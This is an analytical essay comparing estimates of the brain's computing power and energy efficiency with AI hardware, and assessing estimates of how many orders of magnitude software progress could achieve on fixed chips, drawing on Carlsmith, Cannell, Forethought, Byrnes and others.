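The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec used the retina, but Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can also anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

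Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the ten images a second that a human can recognise. His middle estimate assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". They imply that the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

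The third method starts from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, a device with that much power can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases several bits, the maximum is about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and with today's multiplication circuits it is about 10¹⁹. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, so this isn't a strict upper limit on the compute needed to match it. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

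The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One version counts the signals between the brain's neurons and assumes the brain has the same ratio of calculation to communication as eight top supercomputers. A second version compares the brain with a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and finds that the chip communicates at least as well. Carlsmith reports both versions but did not check them.

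| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, neural networks for the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they weren't a representative sample and that the way he found them may have favoured low estimates. The overlap between the methods only weakly supports 10¹⁵, because most of the ranges are wide enough to overlap even if some of the reasoning is wrong.

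### Chips, training runs and a human childhood

The chip in this report's first example sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so by Carlsmith's central estimate it calculates as fast as a brain, but it has far less memory. If the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores about 5 bits, it holds about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Storing that much would take more than a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

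Current language models run on much less compute than this. At the speed of speech, or about five tokens a second, the 100-billion-parameter model uses 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. The gap doesn't show that the model has better software, because a person who is talking is also seeing, hearing, keeping their balance and learning from the conversation.

We can estimate the compute behind a human's learning by multiplying the brain's speed by the time spent growing up. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds:

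10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Over thirty years, this comes to 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. **Learning to adulthood therefore takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP**, with a range of about 10²² to 10²⁶ using Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates. Training the example model took almost the same amount, 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used over a hundred times as much.

AI models and people end up with different abilities, so the gap in compute doesn't show that developers waste 99% of theirs. A leading model can answer questions on nearly every academic subject and write in dozens of languages, while a young adult can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also learn from different material. A person takes in perhaps 10 billion words in 64 years, according to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong. The example model trained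 on roughly a hundred times as much text, but its training included no sight or touch.

A baby also starts with a brain produced by evolution, and the figure of 10²⁴ leaves out the trial and error this took. Cannell points out that the genome can't contain much of what an adult knows. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of what he thinks the synapses can store. But a good learning method might easily fit in that space and still have taken an enormous amount of trial and error to evolve.

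### Neurons in other animals

Total neuron counts can mislead as a test of whether raw computing power alone determines intelligence. Elephants have about 250 billion neurons and humans about 80 billion, but most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain where the most common type of neuron has only a handful of synapses. In the cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and planning, *Brain Efficiency* gives elephants about 6 billion neurons and humans about 20 billion.

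Counting only cortical neurons seems to solve the problem except in the case of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin that has about 37 billion of them. Either pilot whales are more intelligent than we have noticed, or something besides neuron count makes a large difference. Cannell suggests that pilot whales mature faster than humans and so have less time to learn, and that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. These explanations are plausible, but he offers them only after the count has given an awkward result.

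A raven's brain weighs roughly half as much as a cat's, but its neurons are so densely packed that it has about 2.2 billion of them to the cat's 1.2 billion. By number of neurons, the raven has the more powerful brain. Its ability to use tools and plan ahead therefore mainly shows that weight is a bad measure of a brain's power, though people sometimes take it as proof that organisation matters more than power.

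Bird brains lack the layered cortex that mammals have. If a raven can plan about as well as some monkeys, more than one arrangement of neurons can support planning. We can't infer from this whether either arrangement is close to the best one.

Comparisons between related species avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers tested short-term memory in 41 species of nonhuman primates by having them choose among three options after a delay, and found no link between performance and any of 11 possible evolutionary pressures. A follow-up analysis, *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, found that species with larger brains did better, although scores varied a lot. Larger brains contain more neurons, but in primates they also tend to come with longer lives and longer childhoods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

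### Brain volume and test scores in people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. The studies below measured brain volume with MRI scans. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect one. The last column gives the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with brain volume.

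| Sample | People | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 8,036 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Healthy adults from the same data | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| The same, with better intelligence tests | – | 0.39 | 15% |
| UK Biobank, ages 44 to 81 | 18,426 | 0.276 | 8% |
| Adults tested for fluid intelligence | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |

The sample sizes in the first two rows come from *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a 95% interval of 0.252 to 0.300 for the UK Biobank result. The last row, from *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs*, concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The largest meta-analysis so far, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann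 and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 26,000 people in 194 samples and also reports a positive correlation. It compared many ways of combining the studies because earlier meta-analyses had disagreed so much about the size of the effect.

The UK Biobank figure is probably the most reliable of these, since it comes from one large sample and doesn't depend on which studies got published. According to *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions*, meta-analyses tend to overestimate effects because journals prefer positive results. With a correlation of 0.276, someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would have an expected IQ about 4 points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 59% of the time.

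So even by the highest estimate, brain volume doesn't explain at least 85% of the variation in test scores. Men also have substantially larger brains than women on average, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all. According to the review, differences in structure and connections make up for the difference in size. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but nobody has found a simple measure of it. In *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024) found that adding the thickness of the cortex, for example, to brain volume didn't reliably improve predictions of IQ.

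The weak correlation between brain size and test scores is not good evidence that computing power matters little. One standard deviation in brain volume is only about 10%, and AI developers wouldn't expect much from 10% more compute either. Scaling laws concern increases of ten or a thousand times, and human brains don't vary that much in size. The correlation also doesn't prove that extra brain tissue raises scores, since good nutrition or certain genes could increase both.

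### Does training compute predict intelligence?

Cannell claims that for both brains and artificial networks, the intelligence of the best systems is proportional to their total training compute, as long as they have a flexible design and enough memory for what they learn. An animal's training compute is the number of operations its brain performs before it grows up. For a honey bee, he counts 100 operations per second at each of about 10⁹ synapses over the 10⁶ seconds the bee takes to mature, which gives a total of 10¹⁷ operations.

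| System | Training compute, by Cannell's estimates |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

His figure for a human is ten times the one derived above, because he assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The list puts animals and programs in an order that looks sensible, which is impressive for a single number. But the list covers 14 orders of magnitude, and almost any measure of size would produce a sensible order over such a range. The number of synapses alone puts the six animals in the same order. The raven's tenfold lead over the cat comes mostly from Cannell's assumption that ravens take three years to mature and cats take eight months. Counting learning over a whole lifetime would have changed the gap.

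Cannell's list also only ranks systems by his own judgement of which are more intelligent. To show that intelligence is *proportional* to compute, he would need a scale with a true zero. Like any ranking by training compute, his list fails to put Chinchilla above Gopher, or probably GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. He accepts that progress may need new algorithms as well as scale, but he thinks ideas are easy to come by and testing them takes expensive compute.

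He uses the same rule to explain why humans are so different from other animals. On his account, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and evolution had too little time to give it a new design. The extra computing power let our ancestors develop language, after which each generation could learn from what earlier ones had discovered. If this is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is partly an effect of compute, but much of what a modern human can do comes from better training material, since people 50,000 years ago had brains like ours but no mathematics or medicine to learn.

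In 2022 Cannell predicted that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. The largest training runs have since used about ten times the compute he estimated for a human. This is still a weak test of the rule, because he expected the chance of success to rise gradually as projects exceeded the brain's compute by several orders of magnitude.

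### Is the brain close to the limits of energy efficiency?

Cannell's second claim, in *Brain Efficiency*, is that brains already do about as much computation per joule as any practical conventional machine could. If so, once AI hardware matches the brain's efficiency, it can't improve much further, and an intelligence explosion would have to happen without large gains in hardware.

He starts from Landauer's limit but argues that useful computation needs much more energy than that minimum, because a device working at the minimum makes errors about half the time. Moving a signal also takes energy. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that lose energy as they pass a bit along. He thinks a synapse multiplies two quantities with a precision of up to 8 bits, and that this takes about 100,000 noisy electrical charges. For a whole brain, he estimates up to about 1 watt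 for the wiring and 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. The brain uses about 10 watts by his figures, so it would be within a factor of about ten of the limit he estimates.

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Jake Cannell's argument. In the discussion of the offer, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant doubted that synapses are anywhere near a physical limit. To transmit one pulse, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and thousands of ions flow through the cell membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to be precise, because it stores a value, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts the value during learning, rather than just passing on a yes or no.

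Another participant answered that Cannell was confusing the computation needed to imitate a synapse with the computation the synapse contributes to thinking. Imitating a pocket calculator's circuits exactly would take far more operations than doing the same sums directly. At most, Cannell's argument shows that nobody could simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts. A machine could still do the same thinking in some other way on less power.

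The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the limit on wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. Chips send signals at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in the wire. The energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, so using a voltage several hundred times lower would cut the loss by a factor of up to about a million. Byrnes thinks this would be very hard in a real chip, but not physically impossible.

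A counterexample came from ordinary cable. Cannell had put the minimum loss in a wire at about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit for each millimetre. A certain coaxial cable, 100 metres long, loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt signal and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of the supposed minimum. A thick cable is no use inside a chip, but a fundamental limit should apply to it too. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid and that he had become much more sceptical, though he still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. He describes himself as a layman in judging the contest, but the cable calculation is simple to check, and it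 is a serious problem for any claim that physics sets the limit where Cannell put it.

### Cooling, power and speed

Cannell also argued that brains can't be much smaller because they would overheat. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvins (roughly 900 °C). A critic pointed out that he had used the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. Blood cools the brain by direct contact and is at most about 2.5 °C cooler than the brain, so a much colder coolant, such as liquid nitrogen, could remove heat far faster.

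Cannell replied that the temperature was meant only to show what would happen without cooling, and that it wasn't central to his case. A brain shrunk to a tenth of its width would still have to shed the heat of its synapses through a hundredth of the surface area. He added that a colder machine wouldn't save energy overall. At a tenth of the temperature, Landauer's minimum is a tenth as large, but a perfect refrigerator would use nine times that reduced amount to pump the heat out, which cancels the saving. Cold coolant could still make a compact, fast machine possible.

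A more basic objection is that computers needn't be as energy-efficient as brains, because a data centre can buy electricity, while an animal has to find food to power its brain. A machine with human abilities that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Cannell largely agreed, but said that efficiency still matters for robots. He also put the world's total power production at under 5 terawatts, enough to run only 250 million such machines. He agreed that the supply of chips is a tighter constraint than power, but said in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that the main obstacle at the time was not knowing the right algorithms.

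Cannell observes that neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. He attributes the brain's slowness to energy limits, since a brain sped up a thousand times would use about 10 kilowatts, and one sped up a million times would use 10 megawatts. The brain can still recognise an object in a tenth of a second, enough time for only about a dozen sequential steps. He therefore claims that no superintelligence on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

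The last condition makes the claim much weaker than it sounds, as a critic complained, because an artificial brain on such hardware could be far faster than a human. Cannell accepts this and says the brain is efficient per step, not fast. He adds that using more chips doesn't automatically increase speed. If a brain-sized network needs a thousand chips just to fit in memory, those chips can run a thousand copies of it at about human speed, but not one copy a thousand times as fast, because each step still has to read the whole network from memory. This is an obstacle for today's chips, but designs that store and process data in the same place, as synapses do, could reduce it.

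### Operations per joule and results per operation

Even if Cannell were right about all the physics, he would have shown only that brains perform many operations for each joule. What a machine achieves with its energy depends on two things:

tasks per joule = operations per joule × tasks per operation

Physics limits the first factor for a given kind of machine. The second depends on the software, which *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out.

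Each of the brain's operations may use almost as little energy as possible, but the brain can still be inefficient at a task if it needs too many of them. Suppose somebody takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. By Carlsmith's central estimate, their brain does the equivalent of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that time, while a chip needs one FLOP for the same multiplication. Cannell accepts that brains are inefficient at multiplying large numbers and argues that we should judge them on tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. But proving theorems and designing experiments also matter for questions about intelligence in general, and evolution had little reason to make brains efficient at either.

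A participant in the prize discussion made a similar point about people. Einstein's brain didn't have twice as many neurons as the average brain or use twice as much power, yet he was far more productive as a physicist. The participant attributed this to something like better software. Part of the difference may have been wiring he was born with, and part must have been education, interests and luck. None of these factors affects how many operations a brain performs per joule, so two brains with nearly the same energy efficiency can differ greatly in what they achieve.

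## Estimates of how much room is left

Energy limits on chips and brains don't show how much better software could get. Davidson and Houlden give the most explicit estimate in Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion. They consider the first AI that can do all the research at an AI company, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that when such a system arrives, software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limit. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so closing that gap with the same chips would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

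### From human learning to the limit

The estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human needs to learn to adulthood. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could manage by 2030. They assume that, once trained, it does as much research per FLOP as an expert's brain. On these assumptions, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. That is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6 because the inputs are uncertain.

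They then list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a human does, with a range for each.

| Possible improvement | Reason | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | The brain has far more synapses than experiences to learn from | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only part of their lives learning their job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | Outstanding teaching material makes learning much faster | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
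| No biological constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse learns only from what happens nearby | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best human variations combined | People differ a lot in ability | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and misses good designs | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | AI copies could exchange internal signals instead of words | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
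| All seven multiplied | | 7,000 to 90 trillion times | 4 to 14 |

The paper originally gave the top of the last range as 12 OOMs. A reader in the forum discussion added up the figures again and got 14, and Davidson corrected the text. He and Houlden had already cut the top to 10 OOMs because the full product seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. They kept the cut at 10 after the correction:

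(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 OOMs

Forethought's earlier estimate, from its March 2025 note on physical limits, was about 12 OOMs. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which puts it 5 OOMs behind human learning. It then added the same 4 to 10 OOMs, giving a range of 9 to 15, and took the midpoint. The two estimates share most of their inputs, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The answer also depends on the starting point, since a model that takes ten times as much compute to train is one OOM further from the same limit.

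### Evidence and guesswork

The estimated gap between AI and human learning has the best support, but its range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude is too narrow. Estimates of the compute behind a human's learning run from about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the AI takes exactly 10²⁸ FLOP, this uncertainty alone produces the whole range. The range therefore leaves out uncertainty about the AI's figure and about whether a FLOP in the AI achieves as much as one in the brain.

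Davidson and Houlden get that equality from round numbers. A company with 10²¹ FLOP/s could run a million systems at the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it had 1,000 researchers, that would be 1,000 systems for each, close to the 30 × 30 = 900 in their definition of an automated researcher. With 10,000 researchers, the number of systems for each would no longer match the 900.

The largest estimated gain comes from more training data, and the estimate applies the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. Under that law, a model should train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If we count each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as a token, a 30-year-old has about 10¹⁴ parameters but only 10⁹ tokens of experience. Reaching 20 tokens per parameter would take about 63 million years. Davidson and Houlden read a gain of more than 5 orders of magnitude off a graph, while Tamay Besiroglu,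 who had led the correction of the Chinchilla formula, calculated 4.5.

Repeating the calculation with the corrected formula gives a saving of 4.7 OOMs. But the formula also implies that a network with about 290 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, should do as well as the brain. The largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, had five times as many parameters and was far less capable than an adult human, so something in the analogy must be wrong. For example, a second of sight and sound may contain much more to learn from than one token. If we count ten tokens per second, the saving falls to 3.7 OOMs.

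Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different law. They also point out that animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. That argument is plausible without any formula, but we can't use it to determine whether the gain is tenfold or 100,000-fold.

The gain from relevant data includes a factor of 3 because a computer can study for 24 hours a day and a person for at most eight. Most of the rest comes from leaving out subjects such as poetry and history. That may produce a better AI researcher for the same compute, but it could make the system worse at other things, so whether it counts as more intelligence depends on how we weight the tasks. Better coordination raises similar doubts because it improves what a team can do, but not necessarily what its members can learn.

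For variation between people, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the compute in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take 2^(100/30), or about ten times the compute. The studies of brain volume give a similar figure. If 10% more volume goes with 4 more points, doubling the volume would take about seven such steps and add about 30 points. But this extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the normal range of brain volumes, and it assumes that the extra volume causes the higher scores.

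The remaining ranges are mostly guesses. Davidson said in the forum discussion that he had asked various people how large the gains might be and then had others review the answers. He called the range for a better learning algorithm "especially ungrounded", because it covers every improvement not listed elsewhere. A critic asked why better data should bring at most a 300-fold gain, rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold, and argued that known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty, but thought the guesses still contained some information.

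One argument against the highest estimates is that they far exceed any gain so far. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no example of a much larger gain. But this measures the downward gap, which is how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. Davidson and Houlden are estimating the upward gap, which is how much more capability the same compute can produce. When a commenter pointed out this difference, Davidson accepted that it weakened the argument. Their calculation about the brain's training data has the same problem, because it finds the compute needed to reach the same loss.

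### Changing two assumptions

Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of their range but left the bottom at 4 OOMs, although their reasons for lowering the top also affect the bottom. If 14 OOMs is too high because it requires all seven gains to be at their maximum, the same reasoning makes 4 too low, since it requires all seven to be at their minimum. The total would have a 90% chance of being between about 7 and 11 OOMs if the gains are independent and, for each gain, every value within its range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. But if 14 is too high because some gains overlap, the bottom should be lowered too.

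Some of these gains probably overlap. Removing irrelevant material is one way to improve data. Freedom from biological constraints, the best human variations and a better learning algorithm could all be partly the same improvement. The table shows how the estimate changes if we count only the largest gain in each of these two groups, and if we drop the gain from applying the Chinchilla law to the brain.

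| Assumption | OOMs above human learning | Total OOMs to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| All seven gains, without the cut | 4 to 14 | 6 to 20 |
| No gain from more training data | 3 to 9 | 5 to 15 |
| Overlapping gains merged | 2.5 to 10.5 | 4.5 to 16.5 |
| Both changes | 1.5 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 11.5 |

Merging the overlapping gains gives a range with almost the same upper end as Forethought's cut, but a lower bottom end. With both changes, the midpoint falls from 11 orders of magnitude to 7.5, which is more than 3,000 times lower. That would still leave room for AI to improve enormously while running on existing chips. These alternative figures show how much the estimate changes under assumptions that are about as reasonable as the original ones, but no better founded.

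The estimate could also be too low. One commenter in the forum discussion didn't find 14 OOMs absurd for technology at its limits, and mentioned that transistor costs fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would come on top of human learning.

### Whether every OOM is worth the same

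An OOM of software progress might be harder near the limit, and it might also be less useful. Davidson and Houlden model the difficulty with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Their median starting value is 1.2, and they assume that r falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, progress speeds up for a little under 2 OOMs and slows down for the remaining 9.

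The starting value also involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.4, a value measured for image recognition. They raise it to 4, mainly because better training also makes AI researchers more capable, and then lower it in steps to 1.2. In the last step, they assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limit, so uncertainty about that distance also affects their estimate of how fast software will approach the limit.

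With these inputs, their model gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. Davidson reran the model with a limit up to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress in one rose by roughly 10 percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changed, because even a nearby limit leaves room for three orders of magnitude. The distance to the limit therefore affects the forecast of where AI ends up much more than the forecast for the first few years.

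To predict how useful the gains would be, Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has recently. They cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a gain of 6 orders of magnitude, the bottom of their range, could take a company from 30,000 automated researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap between each of the 30 million and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

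The assumption can't hold for every task. In text prediction, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, the first OOM would lower the loss of the 100-billion-parameter example model by 0.046 and the eleventh by less than 0.001, because by then the model would be very close to perfect prediction. Scientific research may have no comparable ceiling within reach, but nobody has data on what the eighth or eleventh OOM would add to it.

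Davidson also agreed with a commenter that one of the model's biggest weaknesses is its treatment of data. Much recent progress came from training on text that people had already written. AI researchers on fixed hardware would have to find new material or use some of their compute to create it.

### Human-level AI on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's limit on wires, thinks human-level AI needs only modest hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he imagines a system that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on its efficiency, the system could run at human speed on one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a less demanding version of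 human-level AI. Byrnes considers that figure at least 3,000 times too high.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate of the signals between neurons, but uses the lower part of the range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second at 1 FLOP each. He argues that a program could skip most of the biological detail and so need perhaps 100 times less computation, though he says he gives no justification for that figure. He illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, but good-enough imitations ran on 25-megahertz machines. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough. He also thinks a brain holds at most 100 billion bits of learned information, far less than its number of synapses suggests. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes.

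Byrnes thinks the brain's basic method is hard to improve on and that better designs might cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2, mostly by leaving out things like the sense of smell. Forethought's factors are for training and his is for running a finished system, so we can't compare them directly. But they disagree about how good the brain's algorithm is. Byrnes thinks most of the room for improvement lies between today's AI and the brain, while Forethought thinks there is at least as much room above the brain.

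Chess is evidence against a factor as small as 2, at least for narrow tasks. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes adds that a network with under 50 million parameters is probably enough, while a bee has a billion synapses. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it isn't clear how much better.

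Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes much further. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he says that a superintelligence could probably design a human-level AI that runs at human speed on a 286, a chip from 1982. He adds that human researchers might manage it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years. A 286 performs at most a few million instructions per second, almost nine OOMs below Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

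Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim, and there are two good objections to it in the case of the 286. Ordinary video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels a second, and the chip is too slow to do even a few operations on each. The 286 can also use only 16 megabytes of memory, less than a seven-hundredth of Byrnes's maximum for the brain. A program can sometimes recalculate what it can't store, but a chip this slow has little time for that. Both objections are much weaker against the 1995 computer, especially if the AI doesn't need to see.

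### Reasons to expect less

Davidson and Houlden describe Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue that research is harder to automate than it seems, because most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, handling images and other kinds of input, and keeping track of long projects, as well as reasoning. An AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too, so they expect most of its value to come from use across the economy.

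This is not an argument for a low ceiling. Someone could believe that much better programs exist and still expect AI researchers on a fixed number of chips to find few of them, because testing ideas takes compute. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weight in a formula where one can always replace the other:

research input = √(labour × compute)

With the same chips, 100 times the labour produces 10 times the research input, and 10,000 times the labour produces 100 times the input. If experiments are a true bottleneck, the benefit of extra labour would instead level off, as it did in Tadepalli's model for tasks that AI couldn't do. No direct measurement has yet settled which formula fits AI research.

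In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) responds to Bostrom's argument that an AI might rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. He argues that the main limits on an AI's intelligence are data and hardware. Because achieving goals requires prediction, he models an AI as an agent that predicts by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Even an agent that applies the rule perfectly can learn only what can be inferred from its data. Benthall concludes that an agent can't easily improve its predictions on its own, and that policy should concentrate on who can access and store data.

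His argument works for an agent that already reasons almost perfectly, but real systems don't reason that well. Transformers predict text better than LSTMs trained with the same compute, so a better algorithm can improve prediction a great deal. The argument about data is stronger. Forethought counts better data as part of software progress, and if AI systems can't produce much of it without gathering new information from the world, its estimate should be several orders of magnitude lower.

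*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that limits on data, algorithms and the predictability of the world will together stop AI near the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. A reader pointed out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so better learning methods must exist. The author, a computational neuroscientist, admitted in the comments that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the three.

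Weather forecasting is one of the fields where Thompson and colleagues found steady gains from extra computing power. It is also the post's example of unpredictability; according to the post, we can't predict the weather more than three days ahead. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but nothing suggests that this limit is at the human level for most tasks.

Hutter considers the possibility that humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. Behaviour that seemed irrational has often made sense once people understood the goal behind it, so perhaps we already achieve our goals almost as well as anything could. In that case, an AI with enormous compute but human-like access to the world would be more intelligent than us, though not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that humans are so close to the limit but "cannot rule it out". In chess, where programs provide a comparison,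 the best humans turned out to be well below what was possible.

### If the supply of chips stopped growing

Each position implies something different about an AI industry that could no longer add hardware.

| Position | What should happen with fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Forethought | Several more OOMs of software progress, possibly within a few years of AI automating research, and then a gradual slowdown |
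| Byrnes | A sudden large fall in the compute needed, once somebody finds a method more like the brain's |
| Yudkowsky | Human-level AI on ever smaller machines, with improvements continuing for a century or more |
| Erdil and Barnett | Software progress fades after about one OOM, even with AI researchers |
| Benthall | Predictions improve mainly when AI systems get new data |
| Hutter's low-ceiling possibility | AI passes humans by a modest margin, and further software gains make little difference |

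Byrnes makes his prediction in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered. If he is right, a steady or even slowing trend in today's methods would be weak evidence of how much room is left, because the large gain would come from a different kind of AI.

No laboratory has tested these predictions by keeping its hardware fixed. The closest case is the period after GPT-4, when most leading models improved greatly with comparatively little extra training compute. That would be surprising if GPT-4's software had been close to the limit. But developers also used far more compute for experiments in that period, so we can't tell how much they would have improved the models without the extra chips. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about fixed hardware even if the ceiling is as high as Forethought estimates.
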